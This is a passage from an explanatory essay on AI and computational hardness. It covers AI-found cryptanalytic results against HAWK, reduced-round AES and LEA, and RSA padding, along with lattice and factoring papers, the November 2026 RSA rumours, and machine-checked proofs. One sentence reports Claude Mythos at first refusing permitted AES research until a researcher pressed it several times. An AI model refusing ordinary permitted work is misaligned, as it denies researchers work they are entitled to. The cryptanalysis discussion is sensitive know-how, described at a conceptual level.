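steps, where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(x) means e to the power x. For an 862-bit number, ln N is about 597 and ln ln N about 6.39, so the exponent comes to 55.8. For a 2,048-bit number the two logarithms are about 1,420 and 7.26, and the exponent is 81.0. The ratio between the two is therefore about e to the power 25.2, or 9 × 10¹⁰. The table applies the same formula to other lengths and scales up Lu's costs.

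| Length of the number | Work compared with RSA-260 | Cost at the same prices |
|---|---|---|
| 862 bits | 1 | $414,000 |
| 896 bits | 2.6 | $1.1 million |
| 1,024 bits | 78 | $32 million |
| 2,048 bits | 9 × 10¹⁰ | $37 quadrillion |

These figures are rough because the neglected terms change with the length of the number and the memory needed also grows. But $37 quadrillion is roughly 300 times what the world economy produces in a year, and a million GPUs would need more than a million years. Making a 2,048-bit key as cheap to factor as RSA-260 would take eleven more savings as large as Lu's, each applying to the whole computation. Better engineering is a serious threat to 1,024-bit keys, which a government could probably afford to attack, but not to 2,048-bit keys.

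AI can also improve attacks that nobody can run yet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a paper of 23 November in which AI-assisted optimisation reduced the resources needed for a quantum attack on RSA-2048. Such reductions could allow a quantum computer to run Shor's factoring method sooner, but they don't affect how hard factoring is for ordinary computers.

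### Weaknesses in particular schemes and settings

A scheme can also fail because its designers overlooked something, even if similar schemes remain secure. This happened to HAWK, a method for signing digital messages so that anyone can check who sent them. It was a candidate for a NIST standard that would resist quantum computers and had already survived two years of expert review.

HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To recover a private key, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation that turns one lattice into another. According to The Hacker News (2026), Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that an extra symmetry of the lattice would reduce the problem to one with about half as many dimensions, but they said their work didn't affect HAWK at the time.

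Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry that did. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a group of Mythos agents that read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged ideas for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work. Their human supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

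HAWK's designers had published a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for attacks. The attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover its key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It still takes exponential time, so the full-sized versions remain impractical to break, and doubling the key length would restore the original security. However, longer keys would have largely eliminated HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. According to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition.

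In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green finds it particularly concerning that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The attack combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, and he thinks AI is especially good at such work. This is close to what Andersen Cheng predicted when he compared codebreaking AI to the chess programs that help grandmasters. The attack also goes well beyond what neural networks trained on encrypted messages had achieved, because Mythos reasoned about the scheme's mathematics instead of looking for patterns in its output.

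Mythos also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES-128 that has 7 rounds. The full cipher, which has 10, is unaffected. Mythos initially refused, writing that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher. A researcher had to tell it several times to look for new ideas before it found a way to avoid one of the guesses in the best earlier attack. Anthropic estimates that this made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. Matthew Green calls this a modest improvement. The attacker still needs about 2⁸⁹ steps, and must first get 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice encrypted with the secret key.

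The AES attack was also much harder to check. Anyone can run the HAWK program and see whether it recovers a key, but nobody can carry out the 2⁸⁹ steps of the AES attack. Mythos found the AES improvement in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was correct. Matthew Green expects checking to become the bottleneck, since models are even better at producing results that look right than results that are right. Mythos later attacked a version of the cipher LEA that has only 13 of the full 24 rounds. That attack can be checked by running it, because it takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The best published attack on the same version needed about 2⁸⁶ steps.

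Other weaknesses depend on how people use a scheme. To sign a message with RSA, the owner of the key turns the message into a number, raises it to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by the public number. Without precautions, anyone who has the owner's signatures on 2 and 3 can multiply them to get a valid signature on 6. Many systems therefore add fixed data, called padding, before signing. The product of two padded numbers almost never has the right padding, so this forgery fails.

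In November, Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents had found a setting in which padding doesn't help. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* states that an attacker who controls about half or more of the data to be signed can forge a signature as easily as if there were no padding. For 1,024-bit keys, the new method is 1,600 times better than the best earlier attack. It needs less than a thousandth of the computing power required to factor the key, because the attacker never has to find the primes.

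The DeepMind agents, whose work involved researchers from the University of California, San Diego, and the French institute Inria, also found a more efficient way to factor many keys of the same length together. It cuts the average computation for each further 1,024-bit key by a factor of 30. The saving comes from sharing work between keys, so it helps only an attacker with many targets. Neither result threatens the longer keys that banks and messaging services use. Keys of 1,024 bits are already obsolete, though old keys tend to stay in use in neglected equipment.

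### A better guarantee for factoring

On 25 November Google released a paper on factoring by Cogentic, a system of AI agents based on its Gemini 4 model. The paper is about a gap between what mathematicians believe about factoring and what they can prove. The number field sieve works well in practice, but nobody has proved that it always runs as fast as its formula predicts. The formula assumes, among other things, that the leftovers split into small primes about as often as random numbers of the same size do.

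Mathematicians compare factoring methods using the expression

L[a, c] = exp( c × (ln N)^a × (ln ln N)^(1−a) )

The expression is polynomial in the number of digits of N when a = 0 and fully exponential when a = 1. The number field sieve's unproven formula has a = 1/3 and c ≈ 1.92. In 1992 Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved a guarantee with a = 1/2 and c = 1 for a different method. Exame (2026) reports that Cogentic claims to have proved one with a = 1/3 and c = 105 without using unproven conjectures.

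The constant of 105 makes the new guarantee much worse than the old one at realistic sizes. For a 2,048-bit number, again ignoring smaller terms, the 1992 guarantee is about 10⁴⁴ steps and the new one is about 10¹⁹²¹. Trying every divisor up to the square root would take only about 10³⁰⁸. The new guarantee becomes better than the old one at around 60 trillion bits, enough to fill more than seven terabytes of storage.

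The figure of 10¹⁹²¹ steps is the upper bound given by the proof, and the algorithm may take fewer. The paper's priority is a complete proof with explicit constants rather than a useful running time. If the proof is correct, it is a real advance on a question open since 1992, but codebreakers learn little from it because they already used a method whose running time they expected to grow with an exponent of 1/3.

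The 54-page proof may not be correct. Google's researchers gave the system an initial command, and its agents then wrote the proof and criticised each other's arguments. The documentation mentions a complete version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but Google had not released the Lean files when it published the paper. Even with the files, experts would have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one in the paper.

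Both guarantees are upper bounds on the time factoring takes, so neither rules out a much faster algorithm. Cryptographers would like a lower bound, a proof that every factoring algorithm takes at least a certain time, but nobody has proved that factoring takes more than polynomial time.

### Less confidence in structured lattices

Five days later Anthropic published four papers about the lattice problems behind ML-KEM (the standardised version of Kyber) and ML-DSA (a signature scheme of similar design). The papers came from an unreleased Claude model.

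The basic form of learning with errors uses random lists of numbers, each drawn separately. ML-KEM makes keys much smaller by drawing one list of 256 numbers and producing 255 others from it, shifting the entries along and changing the sign of any that wrap around. Cryptographers call the resulting lattices structured. The main worry about such schemes has always been that this regularity might help an attacker.

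One of the four papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* summarises an assessment by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers. The algorithm solves certain structured problems, including some variants of learning with errors, in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows roughly like n^(log n), much more slowly than an exponential. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* adds that Anthropic released Lean versions of the main claims.

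Like the n¹⁰ algorithm at n = 100, Anthropic's algorithm takes far longer than competing algorithms at the sizes people use, even though its running time grows more slowly. The review group estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number, wouldn't be nearly enough to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are already infeasible. Choosing a stronger version of either standard doesn't help the new attack much, because its advantage appears as blocks get longer, and the stronger versions use more blocks but keep each one at 256 numbers.

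Systems for computing on encrypted data commonly use much longer blocks, so future improvements to attacks may be a greater concern for them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called for alternatives for such systems, at least as a backup, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. It says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices and is "a limited signal" that someone could later find weaknesses in them. It found no new attack that works on ordinary computers. It also found none on unstructured lattices, and the other three papers increased its confidence in them.

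Outside experts largely agreed. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist and a member of the review group, told NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers at least as big as the Earth. Another researcher, who had read the work before its release, told NPR that it was nevertheless a surprise "as a theoretical matter". The review group expects improvements soon and says the important question is whether they will make the real standards any easier to break. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits cautioned in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* that such findings are hard to verify because the machines that would run the attack don't exist.

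An assumption can also turn out to be false. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that the number of steps needed to solve SAT with three alternatives per rule grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers have relied on it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI claimed on 26 October that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that Anthropic published its own refutation hours later.

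Impagliazzo, Paturi and the MIT theorist Ryan Williams agreed to examine OpenAI's proof, but said that their involvement didn't certify it. Even if it holds, P ≠ NP could still be true, and Anthropic's paper states that its algorithm has no bearing on solving formulas in practice. Williams asked early on whether the result affected encryption, and OpenAI was reasonably sure that it didn't break anything. It does seem to have helped codebreakers a little in theory, since by the end of November other researchers had built on it to attack structured lattices with ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

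### The November factoring rumours

Before Anthropic published its lattice papers, many people believed that an AI company had found a way to break RSA. On 24 November Aaronson commented on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. He added that he didn't know how much weight to give them. He later crossed the comment out (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, 2026).

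According to Infobae, Aaronson then qualified what he had written. In a post on 25 November, he cited several reliable sources for the claim that the companies were holding back one or more major results about cryptography. He said he was "virtually certain" that such results existed but much less confident about what they were. He also noted that rumours were only rumours, and that what he was nearly certain of fell far short of a fast factoring method. On 27 November, he wrote that he now had specific information that the companies would soon announce a major breakthrough in theoretical codebreaking, which would not put deployed systems in imminent danger. He said he had no such information about the more alarming rumours but felt he had to take them seriously.

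Most readers conflated these claims. On 28 November an app developer, Franz Bruckhoff, wrote on X that he had heard that one of the leading AI companies had cracked 2048-bit RSA. Elon Musk replied that he had "heard this from a few people". The next day Weis, the engineer who had helped factor the 896-bit number, posted a link to the new review group's website. He later said the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post wasn't an announcement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). An organiser of an MIT workshop then changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", which added to the speculation. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, began examining the claim that someone had broken RSA.

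Little of this was evidence about RSA. Musk and Bruckhoff were repeating what others had told them, and so was Aaronson at first. People who repeat a rumour may all have heard it from the same source, so their reports don't count as independent evidence. The BSI's job is to look into alarming claims, and it would have looked into this one even if it was false. The review group and the workshop session did show that Anthropic had found something, but a result about lattices explains them at least as well as a result about factoring. Anthropic had shown its lattice papers to several members of the review group on 16 November.

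Aaronson's post of 27 November was better evidence, because he claimed specific knowledge and others could soon check his description against the announcement itself. Anthropic's release three days later fits that description well. It was a theoretical advance in codebreaking that posed no immediate danger to deployed systems and had nothing to do with factoring. Before the release, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had a copy of the research, also said he didn't believe it affected Bitcoin or Ethereum as they are used today. He later complained that people like him had to reassure the public because Anthropic had not.

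The rumours also confused factoring in polynomial time with breaking the keys that banks use. Either result would be extraordinary, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other. A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow in practice, and one that isn't polynomial could be fast enough to factor a 2,048-bit number.

By early December, nobody had published a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers or a practical attack on 2,048-bit RSA. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged a move to quantum-resistant encryption. Security agencies had been giving similar advice for years because of quantum computers, though some people may have taken this as confirmation of the rumours. A company might still have an attack and be keeping it secret while others replace their systems. But it could easily prove that it had one without revealing the method,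 by publishing the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from the same challenge as RSA-260. Anyone could check them with one multiplication.

### Drawing conclusions about ciphers

The size of a key space limits an attacker only if searching it is the best available method, which is part of the hardness assumption. No machine could ever search 2¹²⁸ keys, but HAWK and SIKE became weaker without anyone searching faster. This distinction matters more now because AI can do some of the mathematical research that leads to better methods, within about a week and for $100,000.

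The opposite mistake is to infer from these successes that AI will break all encryption. Analysts at the newsletter SemiAnalysis wrote at the end of November that digital cryptography would have to be redone, if not immediately, then in "weeks or months, not years". They found it ominous that OpenAI's recent mathematics included nothing about cryptography, but OpenAI may have found nothing worth reporting. If published attacks and the absence of published attacks both count as signs that encryption is about to fail, no evidence could count against the prediction.

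The prediction also requires the assumptions to be false. If factoring takes more than polynomial time, better researchers will find improvements only up to some point. The 2026 results are compatible with such a limit, but also with a serious flaw that nobody has found yet. They include a broken candidate, more efficient attacks on keys that were already too short, and theoretical advances that don't help at practical sizes, but no attack that can decrypt traffic protected by a current standard.

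Matthew Green argues in Cryptography Engineering that such a flaw is more likely in public-key ciphers than in ciphers like AES. A public-key cipher needs a mathematical object with a trapdoor, and cryptographers know only a handful of suitable ones. He thinks too few people have studied these for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. AES needs no trapdoor, so its designers could make it as messy as they liked, and Green doubts that extra intelligence alone will break it.

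Even if every known trapdoor failed, the result would be like Impagliazzo's Minicrypt, where people who already share a secret can still use ciphers. They could also still sign messages, because some signature schemes, including the NIST standard SLH-DSA, need no trapdoor. But strangers could no longer agree on a secret in public, which most secure websites depend on them being able to do. That would be a disaster, though a much smaller one than losing all encryption.

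Mallory Knodel writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break the ciphers built on it. Designers leave a safety margin, and they can lengthen keys or switch to another problem if they have enough warning. The review group therefore recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can replace any one scheme quickly.

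Failed attacks by a strong AI are also evidence that a cipher is secure. The review group asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they spent on each. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a cipher has no reported weaknesses because it resisted a serious attack or because no one has tried to break it.

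## Machine proofs and the P versus NP question

Failed attacks can make a hardness assumption more credible, but only a proof can establish it. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs of several famous mathematical statements, including some about computational hardness. Finding proofs is in general a very hard computational problem, so these results also test the barrier argument.

### Finding proofs and checking them

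A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer can check a proof line by line in polynomial time, but finding one can take much longer. In a language with 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, and hardly any of them are proofs of anything interesting.

The question "does this statement have a proof of at most n symbols?" is in NP, because a proof can be checked quickly. (Here n has to count towards the input size, since otherwise the proof could be exponentially longer than the question.) The problem is also NP-complete. For example, we can turn the dinner host's problem into a search for a proof that "some guest list obeys all these rules". If there is such a list, we can write a short proof by giving the list and checking each rule. If there isn't, the statement is false and has no proof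 from sound axioms. A fast method for finding short proofs would therefore give us a fast method for every problem in NP.

Without a limit on proof length, the problem is even harder. Aaronson recalls in *P vs. NP for Dummies* that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell which statements have a proof. A program can try every possible proof in turn, but if it hasn't found one yet, we have no general way of knowing whether it ever will.

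Gödel saw the importance of the limited version long before anyone had defined NP. In March 1956 he wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann and asked how fast φ(n) had to grow, where φ(n) is the number of steps the best possible machine needs, in the worst case, to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n. If φ(n) grew only like n or n², Gödel wrote, a machine could take over a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. One would pick an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. For proofs of a million symbols, n² is 10¹² steps, which a laptop can do in minutes.

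Gödel thought such slow growth was quite possible, but most theorists now think it isn't. Nobody has found a reply from von Neumann, and complexity theorists didn't learn of the letter until the 1980s.

### Rabin's argument and its reconstruction

In 1974 the computer scientist Michael Rabin used a proven lower bound to argue for limits on AI, in a paper called *Theoretical Impediments to Artificial Intelligence*. The bound concerns Presburger arithmetic, which consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition and "less than" but not multiplication. "Every number is either x + x or x + x + 1 for some x" is an example. An algorithm from around 1930 can decide whether any such statement is true. Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that every algorithm for this task needs more than

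2^(2^(cn))

steps for some statements of length n, once n is large enough. Here c is a fixed positive number. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take about 10³⁰⁸ steps and one of 110 symbols about 10⁶¹⁶. Fischer and Rabin also showed that, for any reasonable choice of axioms, some true statements have only proofs of roughly this length. Even a machine that guessed every line correctly would never finish writing one down. None of this depends on P ≠ NP.

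Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, quote Rabin's conclusion that settling even rather short sentences will be impossible in practice "very often, perhaps even almost always". That goes beyond his theorem, which guarantees only that some sentences of each length are hard. Dean and Naibo give an updated version of the argument, which they trace to Lighthill as well as Rabin:

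1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. The computational complexity of deciding which statements are provable accurately measures how difficult this is.
3. For a wide range of axioms, including the ones mathematicians use, that complexity is high.
4. If a problem is that complex, no computer we can build and use will be able to decide arbitrary instances of it.
5. So AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

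Theorems support the claim about high complexity. No algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from the usual axioms of set theory. Fischer and Rabin proved a lower bound on the time needed to decide statements of Presburger arithmetic. Even for formulas built only from "and", "or" and "not", recognising the ones that are always true is as hard as recognising SAT instances with no solution. Dean and Naibo also argue that the parallel hardware that runs neural networks can't get around this, because a real chip has a fixed number of processors and so can't keep up as instances grow.

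Dean and Naibo expect finding proofs to remain difficult for computers "for essentially the same reason it is difficult for humans", and they don't claim that people do any better. Even if their argument were correct, it wouldn't show that machines are below human level, but it would mean that mathematicians shouldn't expect much help from AI with open questions.

The second premise is the weak point because the theorems cover every statement that can be written in a formal language, while mathematicians work on a tiny selection. Dean and Naibo consider this objection to be "of considerable import". They compare it to testing whether a number is prime, where there has long been a faster test for numbers that are one less than a power of two. The questions mathematicians choose might similarly be easier than arbitrary ones, or they might be harder.

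The statements Fischer and Rabin used to prove their lower bound encode enormous computations, and nobody would study them for their own sake. Mathematicians prefer questions that connect to existing theory, which gives them places to start. But a question becomes famous when everyone who tries the obvious methods fails, so the best-known problems could be unusually hard. General theorems can't settle which effect is stronger.

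Dean and Naibo accepted that a machine resolving a longstanding open question would be highly relevant, but in 2024 they knew of no high-profile case. They examined three smaller successes and argued that all of them came from refined brute-force search, which can settle only statements of a logically simple kind. One was a 2016 proof by a SAT solver that any colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue includes three numbers of the same colour that satisfy a² + b² = c². The number of colourings is finite, so in principle a program could check them all.

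The Riemann hypothesis, which was on Dean and Naibo's list of high-profile questions, is not of this kind. It concerns the zeros of a function that is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent statement that needs only school mathematics. For a whole number n, let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n, the numbers that divide n add up to no more than

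H + e^H × ln H

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. A search could refute the hypothesis by finding one n whose divisors add up to more than the limit, but proving it requires a general argument because no number of successful cases would be enough.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found such an argument with an internal version of Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work in which he chose the directions and Claude developed arguments, far surpassing him by the end. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. The argument was new, unlike the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had translated into Lean in September, which had been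 known since the 1990s.

A day later, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checking programs. Two of these have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Finding the proof had taken weeks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one program checked it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three.

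Bill Gasarch warned in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that someone may mistranslate a theorem into Lean, so that Lean verifies the wrong theorem. This risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib has its own statement of the hypothesis, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the proof's statement matches it. The official certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a more general version, and the checks HeadTopics describes included statements about it.

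Nobody, including Alpöge, yet understands the whole proof. Another Anthropic researcher, Luke Sernau, has cut the code to 300,000 lines, according to Kommersant's *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, and a project on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog aims to make it readable for people. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

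Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Anthropic's proof comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. NDTV quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October. The next day Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted 372 major results among them and noted that only some had Lean certificates. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture had one. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to guarantee an answer even slightly better than a standard method gives. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help.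 Gasarch also points to three researchers who argue that a Lean formalisation doesn't correspond to the written proof.

| Result | Lean version | Outside checks | Review by mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic | Complete | Lean and Mathlib organisations certified the statement and the proof | One mathematician repeated the computer checks, but nobody understands the whole proof |
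| VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic | Complete | Three independent checking programs accepted it | None by late November |
| VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI | Complete | None reported by late November | None reported by late November |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | For some | Some researchers dispute a match between Lean and text | Almost none understood when released |

News reports disagree about how much of this is confirmed. Root.cz (2026) reports that Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof passed the outside machine checks, while Kommersant repeats a count in which the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 claimed proofs by 30 November. Both may be right, because confirmation can involve more than running a checking program, which takes minutes. The Lean and Mathlib organisations also certified that the Riemann statement was the right one, and someone has to do the same for the definitions of VP and VNP.

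Aaronson now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise. This seems reasonable for results that have a complete Lean version and whose Lean statement experts have compared with the original problem. For manuscripts with no Lean version, his assumption is based mostly on the companies' track record.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enough by itself to pass the test that Dean and Naibo set. The complexity of deciding provability in general was a poor guide to whether a machine could settle this question. It is a single question, and arbitrary statements remain as intractable as ever, but Dean and Naibo's conclusion was about what mathematicians do, and mathematicians care much more about the Riemann hypothesis than about arbitrary statements.

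There is also no sign that Claude has a fast general method for NP problems. A system that could quickly find any short proof could also factor RSA-2048, and nobody has published the factors. Claude seems to have worked more like a mathematician, combining existing techniques that suited the problem. Machines can therefore prove deep theorems, including theorems about hardness, while the general problem of finding proofs remains intractable.

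### The determinant and the permanent

VP and VNP are easiest to explain through two calculations on a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. On an n-by-n grid, both use every product of n entries with one from each row and one from each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. A 13-by-13 grid has over six billion of them.

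The permanent of a matrix can count seating plans. Each row represents a guest, each column represents a seat, and an entry is 1 if the guest would accept that seat and 0 otherwise. If two guests would each accept either of two seats, the permanent is 1 + 1 = 2, the number of possible plans, while the determinant is 1 − 1 = 0.

The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant, so Gaussian elimination can turn nearly half the entries into zeros and finish in about n³ steps. The same operation changes the permanent, and the best known methods for computing the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps. A computer can quickly tell whether any seating plan exists, because this is the pairing problem Aaronson gave as an example of a problem in P. But Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the plans is as hard as counting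 the solutions to any problem in NP.

Valiant then asked what a computer could do using only addition and multiplication, with intermediate results available for reuse. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow sets out the definitions. VP contains the families of polynomials that need only polynomially many of these operations. (Their degree and number of variables must also grow only polynomially.) The determinant is in VP. A family is in VNP if each polynomial f in it is a sum

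f(x) = Σ g(x, e)

where g comes from a family in VP and e runs through all 2ᵐ strings of m zeros and ones, with m polynomial in n. This resembles NP, where the question is whether any of 2ᵐ possible proofs passes a quick check. In VNP, we add up the results for all of them.

The permanent is in VNP, and Valiant showed that it is as hard as anything there. VP and VNP are therefore different exactly if the permanent needs more than polynomially many operations. (The exception is arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are then the same, so the permanent equals the determinant.)

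Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of 2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c. OpenAI's has a slightly weaker exponent of 5/4, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but n may have to be very large first. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, Anthropic's bound for a 1,000-by-1,000 grid is under 3 million operations, not much more than the million entries any method has to read. It doesn't overtake n¹⁰ until n reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

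Both proofs use a diagonal argument, like the one about language models that must give some wrong answers. Aaronson thinks this should let them avoid a well-known obstacle. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that if strong pseudorandom generators exist, a wide class of "natural" arguments can't prove that a problem needs large circuits, because such an argument would also provide a way to tell pseudorandom output from random output. So if modern ciphers are secure, many of the obvious ways to prove that problems are hard will fail.

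### Why VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP

VP ≠ VNP rules out fast methods that use only addition and multiplication to compute the permanent. An ordinary computer can also read individual digits and use them to select its next step, and nobody has shown that this doesn't help with the permanent. Even a proof that counting solutions is hard for ordinary computers wouldn't settle P versus NP, which is about whether finding one solution is hard.

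Fortnow gives an example of how different the two settings can be. To test whether an algebraic circuit computes a polynomial that is always zero, we can put in random numbers from a large range. If the polynomial isn't always zero, the result almost certainly won't be zero. The corresponding question about circuits of "and", "or" and "not" is whether the output is always false. That is SAT in another form, and a few random trials are no help if only one input in 2ⁿ makes the output true.

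### How close a proof might be

The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI published another result about hardness. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. OpenAI claimed that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25, which would require both a faster method and a proof that no algebraic method can do better. Aaronson (2026) had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. On 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, he wrote that he now felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". He puts the chance that P ≠ NP at 96 percent, having lowered it from 97 to 95 after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and raised it by one point after VP ≠ VNP.

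Fortnow disagrees about the timing. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), he predicts that he won't see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine", though he would be happy to be wrong. Such a proof has to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he thinks nobody has a good approach to that. He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. The reader added that ruling out every possible arrangement of spheres also seemed hopeless until someone proved the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing.

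Fortnow's technical point is strong, because the new lower bounds for the permanent and for multiplying grids both apply to restricted kinds of computation, and nobody has explained how to extend them to all algorithms. But experts have recently been poor at predicting when machines will prove things. Gasarch admits that in January 2026 he expected the Unique Games Conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years, and OpenAI's proof is dated that September. In RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Varun Kanade of Oxford says the VP ≠ VNP results may bring a solution to P versus NP closer, but that it will probably need new approaches.

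### What a proof would change

A proof of P ≠ NP would change little in practice, because theorists and cryptographers already assume it's true. It would confirm that no polynomial-time method solves every instance of SAT, a limit that applies to people as well as machines. It would also answer Gödel's question, since no polynomial could bound φ(n). But SAT solvers would work as well as before, and AI systems would still find some proofs quickly. The result would not make any cipher provably secure, because ciphers need problems that are hard on average and have hidden solutions. The methods used in the proof might help cryptographers more than the result itself.

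A proof of P = NP would be a far greater surprise, but it might not give anyone a usable algorithm. The running time could be n¹⁰⁰, or the proof could show that a fast algorithm exists without identifying it. In the second case, we would already have such an algorithm. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that runs every possible program side by side, gives shorter programs more time and checks their outputs. If some program finds solutions to SAT instances in polynomial time, so does Levin's method. However, it is slower by a factor of about 2 to the power of the program's length in bits, which is about 10³⁰¹ for a program of only 1,000 bits.

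Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, says in Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

A fast algorithm would make Gödel's machine real. Anyone could use it to look for a proof of an open conjecture, up to some large length, and the same program could design schedules and search for drugs. Fortnow would prefer this outcome even though it would destroy most cryptography, because he expects it to help cure diseases without the worry that language models "might rise up against us". Gasarch replied in a comment on the post that civilisation would first have to get through a period of broken ciphers, and he doubts it would come out in good shape.

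## Whether hardness limits machines beyond human level

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves every instance of SAT, and this limits people and machines alike. The barrier argument fails because it depends on people being exempt from this limit. Someone can make the ceiling argument without assuming that exemption, by accepting that machines will match people at everything and claiming only that hard problems will stop machines from getting much further.

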